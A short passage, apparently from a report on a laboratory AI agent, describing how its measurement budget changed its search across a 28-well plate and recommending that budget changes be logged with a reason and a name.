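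Those tests also suggest that the budget affects how the agent searches. When measurements were scarce, it typically reached the best well on about the seventh attempt. When it had enough measurements for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one on the 21st attempt, although the team ran that test only once. A laboratory should therefore log a change of budget as it would a change of objective, even if the formula for the score stays the same. Software of this kind could make that easy by holding new submissions until someone has entered the new limit, a reason and a name.
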